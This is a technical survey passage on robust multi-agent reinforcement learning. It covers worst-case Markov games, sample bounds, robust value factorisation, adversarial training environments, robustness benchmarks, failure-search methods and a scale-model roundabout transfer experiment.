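The designer of a robot team does not know in advance which set of physical conditions the hardware will meet. Domain randomisation averages over the possibilities. The worst-case alternative assumes an imaginary opponent, called nature, that always picks the dynamics under which the agents do worst. Nature changes only the dynamics, so every agent still observes the true state and carries out the action it chose, but the outcome is worse than the simulator predicted.

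### The robust Markov game

Small changes in the dynamics can greatly change the outcome when several agents respond to one another. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game between a fisherman and law enforcement, in which the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. One parameter is 0.049 in city A and 0.051 in city B. The equilibrium policies learned for city B lead to no punishments, while those learned for city A lead to a revoked licence.

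In a robust Markov game, each agent instead maximises its own worst-case return, and in the fishing example this gives consistent policies in both cities. The game consists of:

- $n$ agents, $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode. Every agent observes the state.
- $A_i$ actions for agent $i$, with $a$ standing for a joint action.
- A reward $r_{i,h}(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for agent $i$ at step $h$. In a team, all agents have the same reward.
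- Nominal transition probabilities $P^0_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$, which describe the simulator.
- An uncertainty set $U_i(h,s,a)$, which contains every distribution over next states within a distance $\sigma_i$ of the nominal one.

Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues measure this distance by total variation, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}|P(s') - P^0_h(s' \mid s,a)|$, which is the amount of probability that nature must move to turn one distribution into the other.

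Let $V_{i,h}(s)$ be the worst-case return that agent $i$ can still expect from state $s$ at step $h$ under the joint policy $\pi$. The robust Bellman equation computes it from the values one step later:

$$V_{i,h}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\, r_{i,h}(s,a) + \min_{P \in U_i(h,s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_{i,h+1}(s') \Big]$$

The ordinary Bellman equation uses $P^0_h$ where this one has the minimum. Values after the last step are zero, so an algorithm can start at the last step and work backwards.

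Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 9. If $\sigma_i = 0.1$, nature can move 0.1 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, and the expected value drops to $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. With more than two states, nature moves probability from the best ones to the worst. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a slightly different set, called contamination, in which the simulator is right with probability 0.9 and nature decides the outcome otherwise. The expected value is then $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$.

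These losses accumulate because nature moves at every step. If a team must get through ten such steps in a row to earn any reward, its chance of success is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, in the simulator but only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, in the worst case.

### Worse than any real machine

In the robust Bellman equation, nature chooses the dynamics independently for every state, step and joint action. An uncertainty set that allows this is called rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a quick check for whether the choices at different states are independent: no unknown parameter may affect the transitions out of more than one state. Most real machines fail this check because friction, mass and motor strength affect transitions in every state.

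Suppose a warehouse robot has to drive up a ramp and then slide a crate across the floor. A rough floor makes the ramp easier, and a smooth one makes the crate easier. The robot gets up the ramp with probability $p$ and moves the crate with probability $1-p$, where $p$ depends on the floor and lies between 0.3 and 0.7. On any real floor, $p$ is the same for both tasks, so the robot completes both with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.21. But an adversary that chooses the floor separately for each task can make it smooth under the ramp and rough under the crate, which lowers the probability to $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. If another job succeeded 15% of the time on every floor, a policy optimised for this worst case would choose that job, even though the ramp and crate are the better choice on every real floor.

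Researchers accept this pessimism because the alternative is hard to compute. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case value exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets, even with a single agent. With rectangular sets, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time.

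*Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) offers a compromise that ties the states together through shared factors, and its worst-case estimates were less pessimistic than those from state-by-state choices. However, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that existing models of this kind work with Bellman equations only if rewards do not depend on the next state, and that an equivalent rectangular set then always exists. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a tighter set.

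In a game, nature also chooses the worst-case dynamics separately for each agent. Two opponents can therefore prepare for contradictory dynamics, and a zero-sum game generally stops being zero-sum. A team with one shared reward and one uncertainty set avoids this problem because the same dynamics are worst for every agent.

### Equilibria when the model is uncertain

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, brought this kind of game from operations research into MARL, prompted by racing cars that did well in simulation and poorly on the track. In their version, nature can choose the rewards as well as the transitions. They prove that if the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact (closed and bounded), there is a joint policy $\pi$ with

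$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and state } s$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s worst-case return, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other agents' policies. At this equilibrium, no agent can improve its worst case by changing its policy alone. As with other equilibria, this does not guarantee that a team has found its best joint policy.

Finding such an equilibrium is harder. Zhang, Sun and colleagues give a Q-learning algorithm, but it converges only under restrictive conditions, and every update requires solving a game built from all the agents' values. They therefore also developed R-MADDPG, a version of MADDPG with an extra network that represents nature. For R-MADDPG, they consider only uncertain rewards. Nature's network outputs a reward for each agent, and the critics learn from these rewards. Each update adjusts the agents' policies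 to increase returns and nature's network to lower the rewards.

The tests added random noise to the rewards in simple two-dimensional games. In cooperative navigation, all methods succeeded almost every time without noise, and R-MADDPG did much better at high noise levels. A game called keep-away, in which an agent tries to occupy a target despite an opponent, had more mixed results. The table shows how many steps per episode the agent held the target against an opponent trained with MADDPG:

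| Agent's training | No noise | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.1 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

With accurate rewards, the robust agent held the target for less than a third as long. Because a trained policy no longer uses rewards, these experiments test whether agents can learn from unreliable ones. They provide little evidence of how a trained team performs under different physics.

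### How many samples a team needs

Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues ask how much simulation it takes to find a robust equilibrium when only the transitions are uncertain. They assume known rewards, finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that can start from any state with any joint action. Their algorithm, DR-NVI, works as follows:

1. Sample the next state equally often for every step, state and joint action.
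2. Estimate the nominal probabilities from how often each next state came up.
3. Start at the last step and compute each joint action's worst-case value with the robust Bellman equation.
4. Find an equilibrium of the resulting one-step game in each state, then move one step back.

With high probability, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from the result if the total number of samples is of the order of

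$$\frac{S H^3 \prod_{i=1}^{n} A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\, \min\Big\{H, \frac{1}{\min_i \sigma_i}\Big\}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples.

A larger uncertainty set can *reduce* the number of samples needed. At every step, nature can send a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state, so that share of the expected future return is the same wherever the agents are. If two states' values differ by at most $d$ at one step, they differ by at most $1 + (1-\sigma)d$ a step earlier. The difference therefore never exceeds $1/\sigma$, or 10 when $\sigma = 0.1$, even in an episode of a thousand steps. Sampling errors then have less effect because the states the agents might reach differ less in value.

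The product $\prod A_i$ is the number of joint actions, which doubles with every added agent that has two actions. Researchers call this growth the curse of multiagency. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, but with the largest single $A_i$ in place of the product. For ten agents with two actions each, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 512.

Later work narrowed the gap by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to every agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendations. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) presents a method whose sample requirement grows only with the *sum* of the action counts. It does this by changing the uncertainty set so that each agent first averages the transitions over what the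 others might do, and nature then disturbs this average. The sample requirement also grows with the sum under the contamination set.

Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the original set and illustrates the difficulty with two next states worth 0 and 1. A teammate is equally likely to take an action that leads to the first state or one that leads to the second, and nature may move half the probability. The worst-case values of the two actions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. If an agent averages the transitions first, each state has probability 0.5, so nature can move all of the good state's probability to the bad state, and the value is 0. Averaging the transitions first never gives a higher value than averaging the worst-case values, so at the same radius the set used by Shi, Gai and colleagues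 is at least as pessimistic as the original.

This also means that a single sampled next state cannot give an unbiased estimate of the worst-case value. Wang's algorithm therefore draws a batch of $n$ next states for the joint action that the agents actually chose and computes the worst case for the batch. On average, the error is at most the spread of the values divided by $2\sqrt{n}$, however many states there are. Every agent learns from the same batch. With $A_*$ as the largest action count and $D = \max_i \min\{H, 1/\sigma_i\}$, the total is of the order of

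$$\frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

For small teams, the higher powers of $H$, $D$ and $1/\varepsilon$ make this bound larger than that of DR-NVI. With ten steps, $\sigma_i = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and two actions per agent, it is smaller only with 18 or more agents. At 18 agents, it is about two billion samples per state, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are upper bounds, so an algorithm may need far fewer samples, but they are too large to be useful for planning a robot's training.

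When training does find a robust equilibrium, the resulting policies hold up against the kind of adversary they were designed to withstand. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) tested a robust learner and an ordinary one against a worst-case adversary throughout training. The robust learner quickly reached a high, stable return, while the ordinary learner's return stayed lower.

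### Robust values for agents that choose alone

In practice, agents in a team use neural networks, observe only part of the environment and have no shared signal. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods such as QMIX, in which each agent picks its own highest-valued action and these choices together should form the best joint action. The adaptation is meant to make this hold for worst-case values as well.

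Making each agent robust separately does not achieve this. In their example, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the dynamics follow either model A or model B. The table shows the team's value for each pair of actions:

| Actions | Model A | Model B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

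In each model, the team's value is the sum of one value per agent. The first agent's actions 1 and 2 are worth 0 and 0.3 in model A, and 0.2 and 0.1 in model B. The second agent's are worth 0.7 and 0.4 in model A, and 0.5 and 0.6 in model B. If each agent judges an action by its lower value across the two models, the first compares 0 with 0.1 and chooses action 2, while the second compares 0.5 with 0.4 and chooses action 1. Together they guarantee only 0.6, although matching actions would have guaranteed 0.7. The first agent judged action 1 by its value in model A and the second judged it by its value in model B, but the two models cannot both be true.

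Qu and colleagues propose that all agents take their values from one shared worst-case model. In their theorem, this model is worst for the team's most robust joint action. That condition seems too weak, because in the example both models give 0.7 for matching actions, yet following either one alone leads the agents to choose different actions. The shared model has to be worst for every joint action at once. A rectangular set contains such a model, which in this example gives 0.4 for actions (1, 2) and 0.6 for actions (2, 1).

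But in this combined model, each agent's better action depends on the other's, and neither a sum nor QMIX's mixing network can represent that dependence. The guarantees for these architectures assume that the team's value can be split into individual values in every model in the set. The example shows that this assumption can easily fail, even when it holds for each realistic model. If it holds for the whole set and the set includes the real environment, the team's worst-case value is a lower bound on its value in the real environment.

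The training change is small. Each agent's network still sees only its own history, and training still uses the team's reward. Only the target for the team's value changes. The derivation assumes a "fail state" that is worth nothing, to which nature can send the team. For a contamination set of size $\rho$, the target is

$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\, Q_{tot}(h', \bar a')$$

where $h'$ is the agents' next joint history and $\bar a'$ consists of each agent's own preferred next action. This is exactly ordinary QMIX with a lower discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for 10% of its value, compared with 82% in ordinary training. For a total-variation set, the target is instead

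$$r + \gamma \max_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta - \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Q_{tot}(h', \bar a'),\, 0)\big]\Big\}$$

and an additional network learns the threshold $\eta$. In the earlier example with values 10 and 0, the best threshold is 10, and the braces give $9 - 1 = 8$, as before.

Qu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated heating and cooling of buildings, training teams in one climate and season and then running them in others. The table gives normalised rewards when both climate and season changed, averaged over five training runs. VDN adds up the agents' values, QTRAN is similar to QMIX but has fewer restrictions, and GroupDR trains on several fixed environments with an emphasis on the worst.

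| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| GroupDR | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Contamination set | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Total-variation set | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The standard errors are mostly between 0.03 and 0.08, so the improvement is clear for VDN but could be chance for QMIX. When only the season changed, the total-variation set raised all three scores by 0.02 to 0.05. GroupDR scored far below ordinary training in that test, despite training in several environments.

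In the StarCraft test, three units fight five on a SMAC map, and Qu and colleagues shifted the environment by adding noise to every agent's reading of the enemy's positions. Small values of $\rho$ raised the win rate well above that of ordinary VDN and QMIX, but the gain shrank as $\rho$ grew further, and large values did harm. They attribute this decline to excessive caution. Since these runs used only the contamination set, a more concrete explanation is that a high $\rho$ makes the team too short-sighted to win a long fight. The lower bound does not explain the gain at small $\rho$, because constant noise on continuous readings changes almost every observation history and so puts the test environment far outside any small uncertainty set.

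Robust training sometimes improved nominal performance too. Qu and colleagues suggest that robust training reduces errors caused by partial observations and decentralised choices. Discounting the future more heavily can also make value estimates more stable, which might have the same effect. Qu and colleagues chose $\rho$ by training in one climate and validating in two others, so a designer copying this method needs examples of changed conditions.

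### Learning which environments to train in

A generator of training environments offers a way round the impossible machines. It draws one complete set of physical parameters $\xi$ for a whole episode, so the floor is either rough or smooth throughout. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Method Based on Adversarial Domain Randomization* (2023) uses an adversarial generator as the nature player for two drones that carry a package together. In general form, the generator $g_\phi$ and the team train on opposite objectives:

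$$\max_\pi \min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim g_\phi}\left[J(\pi;\xi)\right]$$

Uniform randomisation is the same problem with $g_\phi$ fixed. Learning $g_\phi$ matters most when failure requires several unfavourable conditions at once. Suppose five parameters vary, and the drones drop the package only if all five are in the worst tenth of their ranges. Uniform draws produce this combination once in 100,000 episodes on average, whereas a generator can learn to produce it in most episodes.

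The generator can also converge on the single worst setting, which causes the same overfitting and cycling seen with other adversaries. Uniform randomisation keeps every setting in training but uses many episodes on easy ones.

A generator also makes the limits of the ranges more important. If the ranges include a package too heavy for any pair of drones, uniform randomisation wastes a few episodes on it, but an adversarial generator will choose it constantly. Google Research's *PAIRED* (2021) avoids this with the kind of reward described earlier for adversarial teammates. It rewards the generator for regret, which is a second learner's score minus that of the agent in training, so the generator gets no reward for choosing an impossible package.

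According to the two-drone study, uniform randomisation causes slow convergence and unstable policies. Tests on a real two-drone transport task found the study's method more effective than traditional ones. The method also replays the most informative experiences more often to speed up training, so faster learning alone would not show that the generator helps.

Uniform randomisation can be a strong alternative to an adversarial generator when its ranges suit the hardware. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested policies in real flights of single racing drones. Policies trained with 10% variation earned the most reward, those trained with 30% earned less, and those trained with none missed the gates. An adversarial generator given the same 30% range would probably choose mostly values near the extremes and make the drones even more cautious. Such a generator is most likely to be worth using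 when a wide range is unavoidable and the worst combinations in it are rare but survivable.

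## Whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to another

Most defences prepare a team for one kind of disturbance, but a deployed team may face several, such as noisy sensors, a weak motor and a faulty teammate. In the StarCraft comparisons, teams that withstood one attack often collapsed under another, which gives some reason to doubt that robustness carries over. Li and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale, in 82,620 experiments with 18 tasks and 13 disturbances.

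### Reward during a disturbance and after it

All 18 tasks ran in simulation, though most of the simulators model real robots or use real traffic and power data. In six tasks, two agents each control a robot hand, and the hands stack blocks or throw objects to each other. In another six, drones fly to targets without colliding. Three tasks involve traffic lights or lines of cars, and in the remaining three, 6 to 38 agents keep the voltage in a power grid within safe limits.

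Li and colleagues trained their teams without disturbances, using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. They varied one training setting at a time, which by their count gave 34 versions, and trained each version on every task with five random seeds, for a total of 3,060 teams. They tested each team 27 times, once without a disturbance, 13 times during one and 13 times after it had ended.

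Six disturbances alter observations with random, gradient-based or learned errors. Each kind of error affects either all agents with a budget of 0.1 or one agent with a budget of 0.2. Six more disturbances replace actions, following the same pattern. The last one varies the environment, for example the number of obstacles or the demand for electricity.

Tests during a disturbance measure robustness, and tests after it measure resilience. A team can have either property without the other. Two drones with separate targets flew to roughly the right places under falsified observations but could not hold their positions there. They reached their targets once their observations were accurate again, so this team was resilient but not robust. Another pair, which shared one target among obstacles, was robust but not resilient. Both drones still arrived with only minor collisions when the obstacles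 became larger and more numerous. But the resilience test started them close to the target, where one accelerated too hard and overshot, and then neither could settle. The close start was unfamiliar because they had started further away in ordinary episodes.

### What calm performance predicts

Under mild disturbances, the teams that earned most when undisturbed also tended to earn most when disturbed. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between undisturbed and disturbed performance for each disturbance, and found that it fell roughly in a straight line as the average loss of reward grew. The coefficients they give, 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience (both p < 0.001), measure how closely the results follow that line, not the correlation between undisturbed and disturbed performance.

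The pattern was weak for action disturbances (r = 0.37, p = 0.19), mainly because MADDPG teams coped well with attacks on a single agent. It became significant without the MADDPG results (r = 0.69, p < 0.05), but leaving out data after seeing them weakens the evidence.

Part of the decline may also be a floor effect. If an attack pushes nearly every team to the lowest possible reward, the remaining differences are mostly chance, and nothing could predict them. The practical advice stays much the same. A designer who expects only small disturbances can gain much of the needed robustness by improving ordinary performance, but large disturbances need a separate defence.

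Performance without disturbances predicted robustness and resilience especially well when the disturbance was a change to the environment, with correlations above 0.88 for robustness and 0.95 for resilience. However, these changes included episode length and reward weights, such as the penalty for a collision. Changing a reward weight alters a trained team's score without changing its behaviour. The correlations therefore probably overstate how well performance without disturbances predicts robustness to different physics.

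### Between observations, actions and physics

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of disturbances. A high correlation means that teams that withstand one disturbance also tend to withstand the other. Correlations were much higher between two observation disturbances, or between two action disturbances, than between disturbances of different kinds. These differences were statistically significant for both robustness (analysis of variance, F(2, 153) = 9.53, p < 0.001) and resilience (F(2, 153) = 14.51, p < 0.001).

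The same comparison between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents gave F(1, 142) = 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience (both p < 0.05). Li and colleagues connect this result with M3DDPG, which trains against small changes to every agent's actions and fails when one agent's actions change a lot.

The figures in brackets imply 156 values in the first test, but 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs, so the analysis apparently counted each pair twice. They imply 144 values in the second test, but 12 disturbances form only 66 pairs. Counting each pair once would roughly halve F. The difference between observations, actions and environments would still be significant, but the difference between one agent and all agents would not.

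The two budgets also make it harder to compare errors in one agent with errors in all agents. In the two-handed tasks, an error of 0.1 for each agent gives the same total as an error of 0.2 for one agent. In a power grid with 38 agents, an error of 0.1 for each gives a total 19 times as large as an error of 0.2 for one. The basic point remains plausible, since a team can average out small errors across many members but may have no substitute for a member that fails badly.

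Li and colleagues describe the kinds of disturbance as uncorrelated, but their test doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows only that correlations between kinds are lower than correlations within them, so the correlations between kinds could still be well above zero. For example, if two measures each correlate at 0.88 with performance in calm conditions, they must correlate with each other at 0.55 or more. "Largely separate" would be a fair description for severe disturbances, where performance in calm conditions no longer links them.

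These correlations also come from teams that had no robustness training, so they don't show whether training against one disturbance helps with another, which is what a designer wants to know. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that training single agents against an adversary's actions also helps them cope with changed friction and mass. That makes sense because a push and a heavier body both change how a robot accelerates. A push has less in common with a false sensor reading, and EIR-MAPPO teams, which train against hostile teammates, remained vulnerable to falsified observations.

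*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust and 6 ordinary single-agent methods under 220 changes, and found that the disturbance a method was designed for is a poor guide to which ones it handles well. A method designed for falsified observations did best against both observation and action disturbances, and domain randomisation did best against changed physics and delayed actions. On a normalised scale, the robust methods led the ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but by only 5.1 under the largest. In separate tests with several changes at once, two of the strongest methods lost more than half their undisturbed score, a larger loss than under any single change.

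### Why the algorithms differ

The three algorithms were about equally robust overall, but MADDPG did better under action disturbances, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better under observation disturbances. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random exploration noise it adds to its actions throughout training, so that its agents always practise with slightly wrong actions. MAPPO and HAPPO also start out acting randomly, but their policies become more predictable as they improve. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO under observation disturbances to their centralised critic.

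The explanation for observations is doubtful, because MADDPG has centralised critics too. The explanation for actions is more convincing, and Li and colleagues could have tested it, because they trained MADDPG with five levels of exploration noise, from 0.001 to 1. If practice with wrong actions protects the team, robustness to action disturbances should rise with the noise, at least until the noise prevents learning. They report only that the effect of more exploration noise depended on the task. The three algorithms also differ in many other ways, including how they reuse old experience, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

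### Tuning can look like a better method

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In 9 of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of algorithm. Li and colleagues picked the best settings for each task and raised undisturbed performance by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% on average, without adding any defence.

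Those percentages are relative to how much the default team had improved on an untrained one, so if the default team gained only 1 point through training, one extra point counts as a 100% improvement. Li and colleagues also chose the settings using the same scores that they then report. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured score has a typical random error of 5 points, the best-looking setting will appear about 9 points better than it is. The same problem affects their advice to keep the version of a team that scores best during training, because they choose that version by its performance under the test disturbances.

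A further experiment is less exposed to this problem because it tested the settings on teams that had not been used to choose them, although the tasks and disturbances were the same. Li and colleagues trained teams with ERNIE, the defence that penalises abrupt changes in a policy, using the settings they had chosen for ordinary teams. Compared with ERNIE at its default settings, undisturbed performance rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%.

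If a paper tunes its new method but runs the older ones at their defaults, a gain of a third in robustness could come from the tuning alone. Testing ERNIE only at its defaults would likewise understate what it can do. The percentages compare ERNIE with itself, so they don't show whether a tuned ERNIE team beats a tuned team with no defence. They also don't show that any particular earlier result is wrong, but they do make a 10 or 20% lead over untuned rivals weak evidence that a new defence is better.

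Copying good settings from another paper is only a partial solution, because a setting that helps on one task can hurt on another. On a StarCraft map with three marines a side, where the marines can all use the same policy, sharing one policy network among the agents raised MAPPO's reward from 11.6 to 18.6. In a simulated half-cheetah whose joints are separate agents with different jobs, sharing lowered the reward from 28,280 to 19,273.

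The evidence for the general recommendations is also mixed. Li and colleagues advise using a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy, and the Leaky ReLU activation function instead of the usual ReLU. In their analysis of combined settings, the higher critic learning rate also helped. Leaky ReLU helped when it was the only change, but had a small negative weight in that analysis.

### Searching for situations in which a team fails

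A fixed list of disturbances can miss weaknesses that nobody thought to test. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches for starting positions in which a trained team plays badly. They applied it to TiZero, a simulated football team of ten learning agents and a goalkeeper controlled by the game. TiZero had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier learned teams by a wide margin.

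MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, consisting of 48 versions saved during its training and three simple programs that come with the game. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps one scenario for each combination of cell and reference policy. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored scenario and its reference policy.
2. Shift the ball and players by small random amounts.
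3. Play short episodes from there, some with the reference policy against TiZero and some with TiZero against itself.
4. Store the new scenario if its score is higher than that of the scenario currently in its cell.

The score estimates regret:

$$V(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi_{\mathrm{TiZero}}) - V(\pi_{\mathrm{TiZero}}, \pi_{\mathrm{TiZero}})$$

$V$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 otherwise. As in PAIRED, a hopeless position gets no credit. The search keeps one scenario per cell so that it doesn't return hundreds of versions of the same mistake.

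In about 90% of the scenarios that MADRID found, a weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted, and three of them failed to stop an opponent who walked past with the ball.

The 90% comes from scenarios that the search selected for failure, so it is a poor estimate of how often TiZero fails in a match. From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. The search can place players anywhere, including in positions that may never arise in play. Samvelyan and colleagues also averaged only four repetitions per scenario, so some high scores are probably due to luck. The offside passes are still informative, because a team that understood the rule would not make them from any position.

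Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for such failures more cheaply, using the agents' own predictions. Agents with a shared reward should expect similar returns from the same situation. Their method, DisQ, compares the highest value that each agent's network assigns to any action at the start of an episode:

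$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j}\left|\max_{a} Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_{a} Q_j(o_j, a)\right|$$

If one agent expects 100 and another expects 20, the difference is 80. DisQ measures $D$ in 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold that $D$ exceeds in about a tenth of starting states. It then simulates only the tests above that threshold.

The table shows the percentage of completed test episodes that failed. An episode fails if its reward is among roughly the worst 5% under random testing, so the first column is about 5 by definition. The genetic search repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards.

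| Game | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guides listener | Separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Speaker guides listener | Shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Two agents cover landmarks | Separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Three agents cover landmarks | Shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies | Shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

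In the best case, DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The plain genetic search found 2,691 in 25,000 episodes, so DisQ is most useful when only a limited number of episodes can be run. With three agents and a shared network, it was worse than no filter. It also steered the search poorly when the policies were only partly trained, because their value estimates were still poor.

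Many failures begin without a large gap between the agents' value estimates. With two agents and separate networks, 22% of failures had a large gap at the start, 60% developed one later, and 18% never did. In the zombie game with a shared network, 85% of failures never had one. One reason may be that agents can expect the same reward from incompatible plans. For example, two vehicles that each expect to cross a junction first may both predict a high return just before they collide.

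The method also needs value estimates that are comparable across agents. In the usual form of MAPPO, all agents share one critic, so there are no separate estimates to compare. QMIX trains only the combination of its agents' values, so a difference between two agents' values may not be meaningful. Low reward is an imperfect sign of poor coordination. Two agents with separate networks collided in 48% of failed episodes and in 22% of the others.

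### What a sound robustness test includes

A sound test disturbs observations, actions and physics separately and then together, at several strengths, and reports the undisturbed reward beside every result. It reports the average and the worst case, and measures recovery after the disturbance ends. It also separates changes to the physics from changes to the reward.

Large errors in one agent and small errors in all agents need separate tests. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible because the number of possible groups of disturbed agents grows exponentially with team size, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups. A designer can instead test each agent alone and then test a sample of the larger groups.

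Every method in a comparison should get the same tuning effort. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends trying at least the same number of settings for each algorithm. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu found that the best settings can depend on the random seed, so researchers should tune on some seeds and test on others. An example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the whole budget: 30 validation runs for tuning, then fixed settings on five new seeds.

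Robustness tests should use some disturbances that were left out of tuning, or the settings will be fitted to the test attacks. The comparison should include a tuned team with no defence and another trained on random disturbances, since random training did surprisingly well under the Wolfpack attack. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) proposes a common evaluation protocol, which would make results easier to compare between papers.

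After these planned tests, the designer should train new adversaries against the finished team and search for starting states in which it fails. The designer should list the failures from that search separately, because a search for failures cannot estimate how often they occur in normal use.

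## Results on physical vehicles and robots

### A roundabout at 1:25 scale

*Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct comparison of random noise with a learned adversary on physical vehicles. The researchers trained seven policies in the traffic simulator SUMO and ran each one, without further training, on 1:25-scale cars in a model roundabout at the University of Delaware.

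Two groups of cars reach the roundabout at about the same time, two to five from the north and two to eight from the west. A learned policy drives the first car in each group, and the cars behind follow a standard model of human driving. Northern cars have to give way to traffic already on the roundabout, so they queue if the western group arrives first. Under every learned policy, the western leader prevents this queue by slowing down to let the northern group through. A single network receives data on the surrounding traffic and sets both leaders' accelerations, so execution is centralised.

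Three of the policies were trained with Gaussian noise added to their observations, their actions or both. Three others were trained against a learned adversary that could change observations, actions or both. The seventh was trained with neither noise nor an adversary. In the baseline runs, the human-driving model controlled every car.

| Training | Mean travel time | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
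| Baseline, no learned cars | 23.6 s | 47 | 0 |
| No noise | 22.8 s | 32 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise on observations | 23.0 s | 18 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise on actions | 23.1 s | 37 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise on both | 25.8 s | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary on observations | 21.4 s | 26 | 10 |
| Adversary on actions | 22.1 s | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary on both | 22.1 s | 29 | 0 |

Training against the adversary that changed only observations produced the fastest policy, but also the only crashes. The two lead cars accelerated hard and ran into each other. The reward may have contributed, because it favoured speed and penalised stopping, crawling, jerky driving and speeding, but did not explicitly penalise collisions. The cars may also have learned to rely less on their observations, as StarCraft teams can, and so failed to brake for each other. Chalaki and colleagues did not test either explanation.

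Cars trained with an adversary on both observations and actions were 1.5 seconds faster than the baseline and never crashed in 29 trials, though that is too few to rule out a true crash rate of up to about 10%. They were only 0.7 seconds faster than cars trained without noise, and some of that difference could come from lighter traffic, because the size of each group varied at random between trials.

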